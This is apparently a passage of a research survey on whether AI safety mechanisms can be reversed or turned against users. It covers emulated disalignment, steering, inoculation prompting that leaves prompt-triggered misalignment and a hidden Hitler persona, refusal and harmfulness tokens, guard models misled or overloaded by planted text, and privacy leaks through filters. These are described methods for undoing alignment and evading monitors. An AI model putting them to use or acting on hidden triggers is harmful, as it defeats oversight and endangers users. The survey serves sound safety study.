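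In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that runs a safety-trained model alongside its base model and combines their predictions to push the output away from what the safety training favoured. The attack needs no further training. They tried it on four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters each, using three collections of harmful and harmless requests. Two automatic judges decided which answers were harmful.

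The baseline was demanding because the base models already had a prompt telling them to behave maliciously. For Llama-2, the share of harmful answers rose from 21.3% with the base model alone to 37.0% with the base and safety-trained models combined. With a malicious prompt, the safety-trained model alone gave harmful answers only 2.1% of the time.

Some of that increase comes from the technique rather than the safety-trained model. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that used only the base model, contrasting its answers under a malicious prompt with its answers under a benign one. An attacker could do this even if the developer had never released a safety-trained model, so it is the fairer baseline under the equal-effort rule.

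| Model family | Base model alone | Technique with base model only | Technique with safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama-2 | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

By this stricter comparison, the safety-trained model added between 6 and 10 percentage points, and the fallback assumption failed in all four families. The Alpaca pair, where the safety-trained version added 10 points, is especially informative because its base model had learned to follow instructions but had no safety guidelines. That base model is close to the reference model that the studies of stripped refusals lacked.

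The averages overstate the benefit to someone with a specific harmful goal, because half of the requests were harmless. With Llama-2, the rate of harmful answers rose from 32% to 46% for harmful requests and from 11% to 28% for harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues explain that the combined system sometimes opens its answer to a harmless request with a few harmful words, then continues with more harmful text. This is bad behaviour, but it is not much use to an attacker. The two judges also did not check whether dangerous procedures would work.

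The team tested whether stronger alignment makes reversal worse by training copies of one base model at seven alignment strengths, the strongest 64 times the weakest, and then reversing each copy. Over most of the range, safer copies became more harmful when reversed, as predicted by the theory. The reversed copies were even more harmful than models the team had trained directly to be harmful.

This pattern broke down at the strongest settings, where the reversals became much less harmful than the directly trained models and some gave answers too brief to do much damage. Zhou and colleagues suspect the cause is the method's main approximation. The formula applies to complete answers, but the method adjusts one token at a time, which may not be enough to imitate very strong training. Harm from the public models also rose at first and then fell as the researchers strengthened the reversal.

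### What an attacker needs

The method requires both models' probabilities for every possible next token, and the models must share a vocabulary. Anyone who can run two related open-weight models has this access. A user of a hosted chatbot normally sees only text, or at most the scores of a few likely tokens. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether this limited access would be enough.

A developer could make the attack harder by publishing only the safety-trained model, but attackers can sometimes substitute a base model from another family. When the team paired Llama-1's base model with the safety-trained Llama-2, 33.5% of answers were harmful, compared with 32.0% for Llama-1's own pair.

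West and Aydin describe an attack that needs no access to a model's internals or probabilities. A well-aligned chatbot will readily rewrite propaganda as neutral text. An attacker could use the before-and-after pairs to train a second model that turns neutral text back into propaganda. The better the chatbot is at correcting text, the better this training data would be. West and Aydin did not test the attack. It poses more of a risk for disinformation than for weapons, because a model that edits finished text can change its slant but could hardly restore technical details that the chatbot had left out.

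### Evidence from steering experiments

An attacker can also reverse a signal by editing the activations inside a running model. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to the activations to strengthen a behaviour or subtracts to weaken it. West and Aydin predict that better alignment will make these vectors more accurate, and so make a model's behaviour easier to reverse.

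Later results give this prediction mixed support. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that hallucination, deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify, and that steering raised hallucination by 60 points on the study's scale. But the distance between a vector's two sets of examples inside the model did not predict how well the vector worked. This suggests that safety training that sharpens the distinction between good and bad may not make reversal easier. The study doesn't settle the question, because it compared different vectors rather than the same model at different levels of alignment.

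It also found that steering too hard makes a model incoherent, much as training GPT-2 without its closeness penalty did. An attacker has to find a strength that changes the model's behaviour but keeps its language coherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows that this is possible. The study took steering vectors from models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of insecure examples, and added them to the original model. The steered model misbehaved more often than the fine-tuned models the vectors came from, and it sometimes gave fluent, harmful answers to requests that those models refused. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure examples had no comparable effect.

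This supports one claim in the reversal argument, that amplifying the difference between two models can produce more extreme behaviour than either model shows. But the vectors came from harmful training, so an attacker would not have got them from a safety mechanism.

Many attacks that undo alignment don't reverse anything. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a model that had lost its alignment after fine-tuning on insecure code.

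The fine-tuned model's probabilities for a harmful passage closely resembled the base model's, while the aligned version made the passage much less likely. The study concludes that fine-tuning had eroded the alignment and returned the model to its earlier tendencies. In the formula, the multiplier had shrunk back towards 1 without inverting, which is roughly what the fallback assumption predicts.

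### Scores that only select

A filter's score is also a safety signal, and an attacker who can see it could use it to pick out the most harmful answers. This is a weaker form of reversal, because it does not change the model that writes the answers. If 5% of the model's answers to some request are harmful, 20 attempts will include at least one harmful answer about 64% of the time. The score does not change those odds and only saves the attacker from reading all 20 answers. That could matter when checking an answer takes expertise, as it does with a laboratory procedure, but only if the filter scores working procedures higher than those that merely look plausible. The score does not help if the model cannot produce the harmful answer at all.

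## When training ties bad behaviour to a cue

To reverse a safety signal, an attacker needs a second model, control of a reward or access to a model's activations. But some training methods leave a switch that an attacker can operate with just a sentence in the prompt. Developers seldom intend this. They train on data that contains some bad behaviour and take a precaution to keep it out of ordinary conversations. The model then behaves well until a prompt resembles the training data. Testing the fallback assumption here requires running the same prompts on a model trained on the same data without the precaution.

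### How inoculation prompting works

Some models lose their alignment after fine-tuning on insecure code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that such models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Developers cannot always prevent this by removing the data that causes it, because they may not recognise that data or may need the skills it also teaches.

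In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a short instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour to the start of every training example. The developer fine-tunes the model on the original answers, then removes the instruction before release. In a simple test, the team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Trained normally, the model picked up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

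The team used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to counter emergent misalignment. It sharply reduced broad misbehaviour after training on three datasets, one of them insecure code. The models still wrote insecure code, so inoculation limited how far the bad behaviour spread but did not remove it.

Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising. For each token of a training answer, training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. The resulting push on the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so training on tokens the model already expects hardly changes it. In an invented example, a token in an insecure program has a probability of 5% after an ordinary request and 80% after an instruction to write insecure code, so the instruction reduces the push from 0.95 to 0.20.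 Because the instruction already makes the bad answer more likely, training puts less pressure on the model to behave badly in general.

Two of the team's experiments support this account. In one, an instruction that closely resembled a working one but did not mention the flaw in the code gave no protection. In the other, the team taught a smaller model that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

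But a model could also pass the same tests for a worse reason. Every bad answer in the training data follows the instruction, so the rule "misbehave after this instruction" fits the data as well as "misbehave always". A model that learns the narrower rule behaves well without the instruction and misbehaves when it returns. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalisation. A conditionalised model has learned the bad behaviour in full, whereas a cue can trigger little if the instruction kept the model from learning that behaviour during training. In an early sign of conditionalisation, Tan and colleagues found that telling inoculated models that they write insecure code brought back broad misalignment, even though that sentence had not appeared in training.

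### Precautions that pass the standard tests

In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues looked for such cues after three precautions: diluting bad training data with good data, following it with good data, and inoculation prompting. They worked mainly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and repeated parts of the study on the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B. In the main test, they asked every model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. The questions included how to make a quick buck and what the model would wish for. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. The team dropped incoherent answers and counted scores below 30 as misaligned.

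Mixing harmful training data with benign data hid much of the misalignment until a prompt resembled the harmful data. In one dataset of recipes, the fish recipes contained poison. GPT-4o trained with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Another dataset mixed insecure code with helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1's below 2.1%. A system prompt asking for answers formatted as a Python string raised the rates to 25.0% and 43.3%.

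Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 examples of helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions close to 0% of the time, and only 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt.

The remaining misbehaviour that these cues expose doesn't make the precautions harmful. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier results in which GPT-4o, trained on insecure code with no precaution, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time without a coding cue and 65% of the time with one. The diluted model did better both with and without a cue, though the comparison is rough because the cues were worded differently.

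A surprising range of prompts triggered bad behaviour in inoculated models. The team trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. These copies gave misaligned answers even after harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and copies trained on secure code did not. Neither control was trained on the insecure code, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of inoculation from the effect of the data.

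### The persona experiment

The clearest evidence against inoculation comes from a dataset that gives GPT-4.1 a hidden persona. Among 3,000 ordinary examples, it contains 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 ask for the same unusual answer format. A model trained on this data behaves normally until a question asks for that format. Then it sometimes identifies as Hitler and gives misaligned answers.

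Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt, then asked each copy for its name 1,000 times in the unusual format. Without inoculation, 31% of answers named Hitler. Inoculation failed in one copy, which the team left out of the analysis. Of the other nine, four never named Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. When the team restored the inoculation prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

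Naming Hitler is harmless in itself and mainly shows that the persona is active. The eight standard questions are a better guide to harm, and the effect on them was much weaker. The table shows the results of applying the break-even formula to both measures, where a capable attacker is anyone who can supply the inoculation prompt.

| Measure | No inoculation | Inoculated | Inoculated, prompt restored | Break-even share |
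|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies as Hitler | 31% | about 0% | about 100% | about 31% |
| Misaligned answers | 11% | 6% | 13% | 71% |

The first column comes from models with no system prompt, while the attacked models received one. Dubiński and colleagues ran a fairer test in an appendix, giving both sets of models the same prompts. With the inoculation prompt, the uninoculated models never named Hitler. That prompt switched the persona off in them but on in the inoculated models, so inoculation must have created the link between the prompt and the persona.

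But an attacker facing an uninoculated model would have no reason to use a prompt that fails. "When roleplaying, be funny!" made those models name Hitler 69% of the time. With equal effort, the attacker would therefore get at least 69% from the uninoculated model and about 100% from the inoculated one. The fallback assumption still fails, but by about 31 percentage points instead of 69. The break-even share also changes, to half, because inoculation lowers the rate by 31 points against attackers who cannot set the system prompt and raises it by 31 against those who can.

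Most of the case against inoculation on general misalignment disappears in a fair comparison, where the uninoculated models are also tested with different system prompts. Their misalignment rates ranged from 3% to 19% depending on the prompt, so an attacker could already reach the 13% seen in inoculated models given their own prompt. Some harmless-looking prompts also raised misalignment in the inoculated models, including one that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest character.

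An attacker might not need to know the inoculation prompt. When asked to be funny, some inoculated copies of the model named Hitler 90% of the time, while others never did. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates. Ordinary users could therefore trigger the behaviour by accident, and a developer who tested one copy might miss the behaviour in another.

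After training with a second inoculation prompt, a much narrower set of prompts triggered the persona. This prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have done. No copy named Hitler without a system prompt, but the exact training prompt raised the rate to 90%. Deleting "well-known" or "20th-century" kept it at zero, although some rewordings with the same meaning did bring the persona back. Misaligned answers fell to 2% without a prompt and rose to 13% with some of the prompts tested. Dubiński and colleagues present the two experiments as examples of what can happen and do not claim a general pattern.

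### Where inoculation still leaves the model better off

In other experiments by the same team, inoculated models did better than uninoculated ones even when both received the cue. The bad training data was insecure code or bad security advice, written by a different model from the one being trained. For inoculation, each training request said that the user wanted flawed examples for teaching a class. The cue was a similar classroom framing around the eight standard questions.

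| Data and model | Uninoculated, no cue | Uninoculated, cue | Inoculated, no cue | Inoculated, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 64.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Insecure code, GPT-4.1 (repeat) | 35.8% | 43.9% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Security advice, GPT-4.1 | 56.3% | 67.8% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Security advice, Qwen3-32B | 51.4% | 57.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% |

In all four rows, a cue can trigger bad behaviour in the inoculated models, but even with the cue they stay far below the reference. Inoculation would therefore not be a net loss here even if every attacker could use the cue, at least with the cues the team tried.

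A fixed inoculation prompt gave a similar result when the bad behaviour was answering trivia questions with confident falsehoods. Dubiński and colleagues collected false answers from five models and sorted them into five levels by how improbable they were under the model being trained. With the inoculation prompt restored, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate was 0.2% after training on the least improbable answers and 8.7% after training on the fourth level. Copies trained without inoculation scored between 17.9% and 24.9% when given the same prompt. Qwen3-32B's rate similarly rose from 2.7% to 15.8%, about the same as that of its uninoculated copies.

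This fits the idea that training ties the bad behaviour to the prompt only to the extent that the prompt didn't already produce it. Training has little to add if the model would already give the bad answers when asked, but a model that is unlikely to give them even when prompted has to learn them, and it does so with the prompt present. The persona experiment may be an extreme case, because an instruction to adopt an unexpected character doesn't indicate that the answers will match Hitler's life. Dubiński and colleagues suggest instead that inoculation works less well when a model already strongly associates the behaviour with being bad. The evidence so far isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

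Developers can weaken the cue's effect by training a model on its own answers, known as on-policy training. In another version of the trivia experiment, this lowered GPT-4.1's misalignment rate under the restored prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. With a longer inoculation prompt, the rate fell from 18.4% to 2.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 but barely changed for Qwen3-32B (16.1% to 15.1%). For GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code or security advice with the classroom framing, on-policy training removed the effect almost completely.

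Including the reasoning behind each bad answer can also help, perhaps because it explains why the answer is deliberately wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 6.3% after training without the reasoning and 3.1% after training with it. Qwen3-32B again did not benefit, scoring 17.0% with the reasoning included.

These results matter because Anthropic uses inoculation in training its Claude models. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the company's reinforcement learning, which is likely to be on-policy and includes reasoning. They evaluated the models without the inoculation prompt, so they tested only the on state and not whether the prompt might bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. They think all three precautions may still be worth using, as long as developers don't take a clean result on standard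 tests as proof that the misalignment has gone.

### Repairing the switch

A developer who used inoculation knows at least one cue, the inoculation prompt they wrote, and can train the model to ignore it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt. The team collected 200 answers from an inoculated model with no system prompt, then put the inoculation prompt before the same questions and trained the model to give its original answers.

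The three inoculated models were trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. They gave almost no misaligned answers without the inoculation prompt, but 28.9–40.4% of their answers were misaligned when it was added back. One pass of consistency training reduced that rate by 96–100%, to nearly zero in all three models. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead only partly reduced it, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

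The repair also worked on prompts worded differently from the one used in training. Gautam and colleagues tried 17 other prompts, including rewordings of the inoculation prompt and personas that hinted at the behaviour without naming it. After the repair, the reworded and indirect prompts each produced at most 3% misaligned answers in the sports models. The rate was at most 4% in models trained on bad medical advice and 2% in those trained on bad financial advice, except with one prompt that openly asked for malice.

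The method helps less with cues that nobody planned. A developer who doesn't know that the data contains poisoned fish recipes would not think to train on questions about fishing trips. The method also copies whatever the model does without the cue, and Gautam and colleagues cite work showing that it can reinforce existing misalignment.

Consistency training can also create a new weakness. In a separate experiment, Gautam and colleagues used it to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. They then tested whether facts about notorious people, including Hitler and Osama bin Laden, could make the model adopt their personas. When the facts came after the question, the training lowered the model's average alignment score from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100. When the facts came first, it raised the score from 52.6 to 62.5. The researchers think the model had learned to cooperate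 with users who push back, and extended this to users who ask for role-play. An attacker who put the facts after the question would therefore do better against the trained model than against the original, without switching the mechanism off.

### Switches that developers build on purpose

Some safety mechanisms contain a cue by design. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to begin each answer with one of two special tokens, one for refusing and one for responding. The probability of the refusal token shows how strongly the model leans towards refusing. The operator sets a threshold, and the model refuses when the probability is above it. Separate tokens for different kinds of refusal let the operator loosen one category without changing the others.

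Switching refusals off, as an attacker would, is an ordinary use of this design. Jain and colleagues blocked the special tokens for chosen categories of request and showed that this controlled how often the model refused those requests. But their main experiments measured only refusals, and all the models they compared had trained on example refusals, with or without the special tokens. Like the studies of stripped models, these experiments leave the fallback assumption untested.

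Harmfulness tags introduce the cue during pre-training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to find unsafe passages in the training text for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and inserted a special token at 5% of positions in those passages only. The model learned to predict this tag near harmful text, so the tag's probability can indicate harmful output as the model generates it. Their decoding method keeps several possible continuations at once and checks how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest tag probability, then keeps the likeliest of the remaining continuations.

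The team measured attack success after further training on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The rate was 38.8% for a model pre-trained on raw text and 20.0% for one whose data included rewritten unsafe passages, example refusals and moral lessons. Tags lowered the rate to about 8%, but it was about 30% when the team introduced them only during later instruction training.

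Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that tag-avoiding decoding usually works best when the tags are present from the start. But against optimised suffixes, strings of text that a search adds to a request to get past refusals, it held up better when the model had first spent 20% or 60% of pre-training on safe text alone. The models trained with tags from the start separated safe and harmful text most cleanly in their activations.

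Someone who runs the model can stop using the special decoding. Maini and colleagues found that even without it, their safety-trained base models had a much lower attack success rate than a standard one, although the other safety data probably accounts for part of the difference. But that person could also make the search favour the tag, much as an attacker might reverse a reward. Neither team reports testing this. Early tagging makes the defence strongest, and it might also make a reversed search most effective.

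A fair test would compare a tagged model with an untagged one that an attacker steers towards harmful continuations using a classifier. Maini and colleagues have published one of the classifiers they used to find unsafe text, so an attacker could do this. Tags leave a model worse off only if steering towards the tags works better than using the classifier. Until someone runs this comparison, the fallback assumption remains untested for harmfulness tags, where it is most likely to fail.

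Researchers have come closer to measuring what happens when a third kind of token is set wrongly. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried to build an inoculation cue that ordinary language would not trigger. They added a new token to a base model with 120 billion parameters, then trained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the token, and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, using a system prompt that contained the token. A new token has no everyday meaning that could clash with other prompts, and the developer can stop the model from generating it.

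Without the token in the prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the special documents. It averaged 17% across six tests of broader misalignment, compared with 41% for the other model. O'Brien and colleagues then told the model in plain English that it was in quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode, without using the token.

| System prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
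|---|---|---|
| No cue | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox" | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation" | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine" | 51% | 37% |
| Model without the special documents, no cue | 49% | 41% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the same four prompts had produced almost no misalignment, so their wording alone does not explain the increase. The strongest cue removed nearly all of the protection and returned the model to about the level of the reference model. This is an ordinary bypass, in which the developer loses a benefit and little else. The break-even share is about 93% for risky advice and above 100% for broader misalignment. Both figures could change if the reference model were given the same cues, because its rates were measured with a prompt that lacked them.

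The new token also did no better than ordinary inoculation prompting, a simpler technique tested alongside it, which led to risky advice less often and to about as much broader misalignment. The results depended heavily on the set-up. The method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and increasing the special documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens raised the rate of risky advice from 26% to 38%. In models trained with reinforcement learning, replacing the token with English synonyms, or telling the model that it was not in quarantine mode, often still brought out the bad behaviour.

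## Filters that can only block, and the harm they can still add

Unlike harmfulness tags and inoculation prompts, a filter doesn't change the model's weights. It can only pass an answer or replace it with a refusal, which is enough to prove the fallback assumption for harm that comes from the answers themselves. But filters can do harm in other ways, such as refusing harmless requests or revealing information that the model alone would not.

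### Why blocking cannot make an answer worse

Suppose the model gives answer y, and the filter either passes it or substitutes a fixed refusal s. Call the text that reaches the user z, and let H be the harm a text does. If the refusal is never more harmful than the answer it replaces, then H(s) ≤ H(y). Since z is always either y or s,

H(z) ≤ H(y).

This holds for every answer, and therefore for the average, so h2 ≤ h0. The proof holds however the filter decides, so even an attacker who controlled every decision could not obtain a worse answer than the reference model would have given.

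The proof requires that the model have the same weights and receive the same input as the reference model, that the refusal be safe, and that the filter's decisions reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Components that rewrite the input, covered in the next section, break the same-input condition. An ordinary filter can also break it in a conversation, because the refusal replaces the blocked answer in the text that the model receives at the next turn, so the proof strictly covers only one answer at a time.

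The last condition matters when an attacker makes many attempts and learns from each. An attacker who has a copy of the filter gains nothing when the developer adds it to the model. They could already reproduce any attack on the filtered system by running their copy on the unfiltered model's answers and ignoring those it would block. This argument fails if the filter uses information the attacker doesn't have, such as the developer's training data or other people's requests.

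H also has to measure the right kind of harm. For a chatbot it usually measures misuse, the harm people do with the answers. Harms to privacy and availability (whether people can use the system when they need it) require their own values of h0, h1 and h2, because a filter can reduce one kind of harm while increasing another. In an extreme case from *One Word Opens the Gate*, a small general-purpose language model used as a filter missed only 0.7% of the malicious messages in one dataset but blocked every harmless one. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that counted only misuse.

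### Gates with a working fallback

Some systems send blocked work elsewhere instead of refusing. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, analyses a gate that checks engineering work produced by AI, such as a program that draws a machine part. The gate either admits the work or passes the task to a fallback, which might be an engineer. Tan compares this arrangement with the process that did the job before AI, and proves that the share of tasks done correctly changes by at least

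P(E) × (q − η − γ).

P(E) is the share of tasks on which the gate admits the AI's work, and q is how often the old process would have failed on those tasks. The other two terms cover the ways admitted work can be wrong. It can violate the specification the gate is supposed to check (η), or meet the specification but miss the real requirement (γ).

In an invented example, the gate admits 80% of the tasks, the old process would have failed on 5% of those, η is 2% and γ is 1%. The new arrangement gains at least 1.6 percentage points. But if the gate mostly admits easy tasks, and the old process would have failed on only 1% of them, the lower bound becomes −1.6 points and the change may do harm.

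The result depends on the assumption that the fallback succeeds on rejected tasks as often as the old process would have. This assumption corresponds to the safe-refusal condition for an ordinary filter. If the engineer's success rate on the rejected 20% of tasks drops by 8 points, the gain of 1.6 points disappears. An engineer who has seen the AI's rejected draft might repeat its mistakes. Tan suggests withholding the draft, but notes that this doesn't prove the engineer is unaffected.

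In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that a gate's guarantee can survive replacing the model behind it with any other, even a malicious one. The guarantee holds if the model can act only through the gate, the fallback is certified as safe, and the gate works out a whole set of safe actions without relying on anything new from the model.

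Testing proposals one at a time gives a weaker guarantee. If a gate admits 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, a model that keeps proposing unsafe actions has a 92% chance of getting one through within fifty tries. The fallback assumption still holds, because without a gate the first unsafe proposal would have succeeded.

A filter that can only block can still raise the chance of a harmful answer if the system automatically retries after each block. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a request are harmful, and an attacker makes the filter pass every harmful answer but only half of the harmless ones. Each blocked harmless answer is then replaced by a new one that may be harmful, so the harmful share of the answers that get through rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 9.5%. If the system returned a fixed refusal instead of retrying, the chance of a harmful answer would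 stay at 5%.

### Guard models that attackers can mislead

Many filters are themselves language models, often called guard models. They judge text that an attacker may have partly written, so their decisions aren't independent of what they guard against, as a gate's should be. *One Word Opens the Gate* reports that irrelevant text in a guard model's input can change its decision. In one model, such text raised the share of prohibited actions approved from 0% to 63%, under a policy the model had otherwise applied well. A larger general-purpose model made no such errors under the same policy, so the weakness varies a lot between models.

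The study distinguishes fail-open errors, which let a prohibited action through, from fail-closed errors, which block a permitted one. The irrelevant text caused mostly fail-open errors. When one occurs, the system takes the same action as the reference, an agent with no guard.

That changes if the guard replaced another safeguard. A company might let an agent make payments without human approval because a guard model checks each one. The guard should then be compared with human approval, and a misled guard could leave the company much worse off. If a reviewer would have stopped nine in ten prohibited payments, a guard that approves 63% of them lets through about six times as many.

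Having a person review only the guard's least confident decisions doesn't solve the problem, because the guards in the study were as confident in decisions that an attack had reversed as in their original ones. The researchers conclude that these models can reduce a reviewer's workload but should not make the final decision. For the six simple policies in their synthetic test, a fixed rule applied to the relevant details of each action was right every time, which made the guard model unnecessary.

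### Refusals forced on innocent users

Refusing a request for a weapon recipe is safe, but refusing a legitimate request can cause harm. If a filter stops an agent from cancelling a stolen password, for example, the thief keeps access. Attackers can exploit this by making a filter block requests it should allow.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave an early demonstration that attackers can make a filter block safe requests. The attacker inserts a short string into a victim's requests, for instance by tampering with the prompt template on the victim's computer. Using the weights of Llama Guard 3, an open-weight guard model, Zhang and colleagues found strings of about 30 characters that made it block more than 97% of safe requests. Newer versions were more vulnerable. When the string appeared at a random place in the request, it worked 54% of the time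 against the first Llama Guard, 80% against the second and 84% against the third.

The attack was weaker when the attacker had no access to the weights. It succeeded 51–87% of the time against Llama Guard 3, depending on where the string appeared, and at most 16% of the time against GPT-4o, where the safeguard was the model's own refusal training. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on the guard models. Both made the attack less effective, but they also reduced the share of unsafe requests that the guards caught to below 30%.

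These experiments don't show how much of the harm comes from the filter. Someone who can alter every request could also disrupt an unfiltered model, perhaps by telling it to answer in nonsense, and the study did not compare the two. The filter may add to the harm mainly by hiding the attack, since the string can look harmless and a victim may mistake the refusals for ordinary caution. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack doesn't help anyone obtain harmful content. Under this attack, the filtered model is no easier to misuse than the reference, but it may well be less available to its users.

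A newer attack needs much less access. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planting text in material that an AI agent fetches, such as a web page. The text makes the agent's guard model produce long chains of reasoning. The guards used 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual, and delays in complete systems grew up to 148-fold. Text designed against one open-source model also worked on eight others. A single document could also delay other agents that shared the guard.

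The developer has to decide what happens when an overloaded guard runs out of time. If the system fails open, the attacker has bypassed the filter and misuse returns to the reference level. If it fails closed, every agent waiting for the guard stops working. An attacker might also overload an unguarded agent with planted text, but a shared guard lets one document affect agents that never read it.

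### When the fallback is overloaded

A human fallback limits this kind of harm only as long as the people can keep up. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied this in image classifiers, years before guard models became common. Their systems use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image could alter the classifier's answer. When it cannot find a proof, the system withholds the answer and turns to a fallback. If a is the share of images for which this happens, the average cost per image is

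cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an image. If the model takes 1 unit of time per image and a person classifies the 1% for which the certifier withholds an answer, the average is 11 units per image. If an attacker raises that share to 90%, the average rises to 901. Under such an attack, an app store that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers might be unable to approve new apps or security updates.

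To cause such failures, the researchers added corrupted images to the training data, equal in number to 1% of the clean ones. The corruption took effect only when an image contained a particular visual mark. In one test on handwritten digits, the share of certified answers fell from 92% to 16% for marked images and by less than one percentage point for the rest. Ordinary testing would therefore probably have missed the problem.

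The certifier may not have made the system worse. In the same test, the classifier's own accuracy on marked images fell from 99% to 31%, so a system without a certifier would have given mostly wrong answers. The certifier replaced many of those errors with delays, which may be better. But Lorenz and colleagues also describe a version of the attack for attackers who control the whole training process, in which the classifier stays accurate while the certifier fails. A system without a certifier would have kept working under that attack, so adding one gives the attacker a way to stop the system.

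### Filters that reveal what they protect

The clearest failures come from filters that contain private information. Some AI systems block any output that matches their training data, to avoid reproducing copyrighted or personal text. If such a system produces a passage, the passage was not in the training data, and if it blocks one that it would otherwise almost certainly have written, that passage probably was.

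In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this signal on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They took code added to a public project at different times and checked which pieces Copilot could still write with its filter on. It could write everything added after October 2021, which suggests that its developers last collected training data around then.

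In a second experiment, the researchers built a filter that contained 1,000 private keys, the secret codes that give access to computer systems, and placed it in front of an open-weight language model. They recovered about 90% of the keys by checking which guesses the filter blocked, with an average of around 340,000 to 380,000 queries. The model had not been trained on the keys, so the attack would have recovered nothing without the filter. The attacker never had to switch the filter off, since the leak depends on the filter working correctly. A model that had been trained on the keys might have revealed some of them by itself, and a limit on queries would have slowed the attack.

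Filters that compare requests across accounts can reveal what other users have submitted. Developers use them to catch attackers who spread their requests over many accounts. In tests on an image classifier with such a filter, Debenedetti and colleagues could tell with perfect accuracy which of 2,000 images other users had already submitted, because the filter rejected only those. A model with no filter would have revealed nothing about other people's requests. Keeping a separate history for each account would prevent this leak, but attackers could then evade the filter by opening more accounts.

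Filtering the training data can create a similar leak. Developers often delete duplicates, so an attacker can plant a copy of a record and check whether it survived. If it did not, the original was probably in the training data too. In one experiment on images, this identified 98% of the targeted training examples with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with 6% for the best attack without deduplication. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates. Models are much more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly, so removing the copies protects most people from accidental disclosure.

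### Deletion that points to what was deleted

Privacy laws in the European Union and elsewhere give people a right to have their data erased. For an AI model, this can mean unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples. Unlearning changes the weights, so the proof for filters does not apply to it. It can also leak information in much the same way, because the absence of something can reveal that it used to be there.

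Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, showed that deleting a record from a simple classifier can expose the record it was meant to protect. They retrained a model without one record and compared its predictions with those of the original. For one type of classifier, given a deleted record and one that had never been in the training data, their attack picked out the deleted one 89% of the time. An attack on the original model alone did little better than guessing. Publishing only the predicted label, without the model's confidence, prevented the attack.

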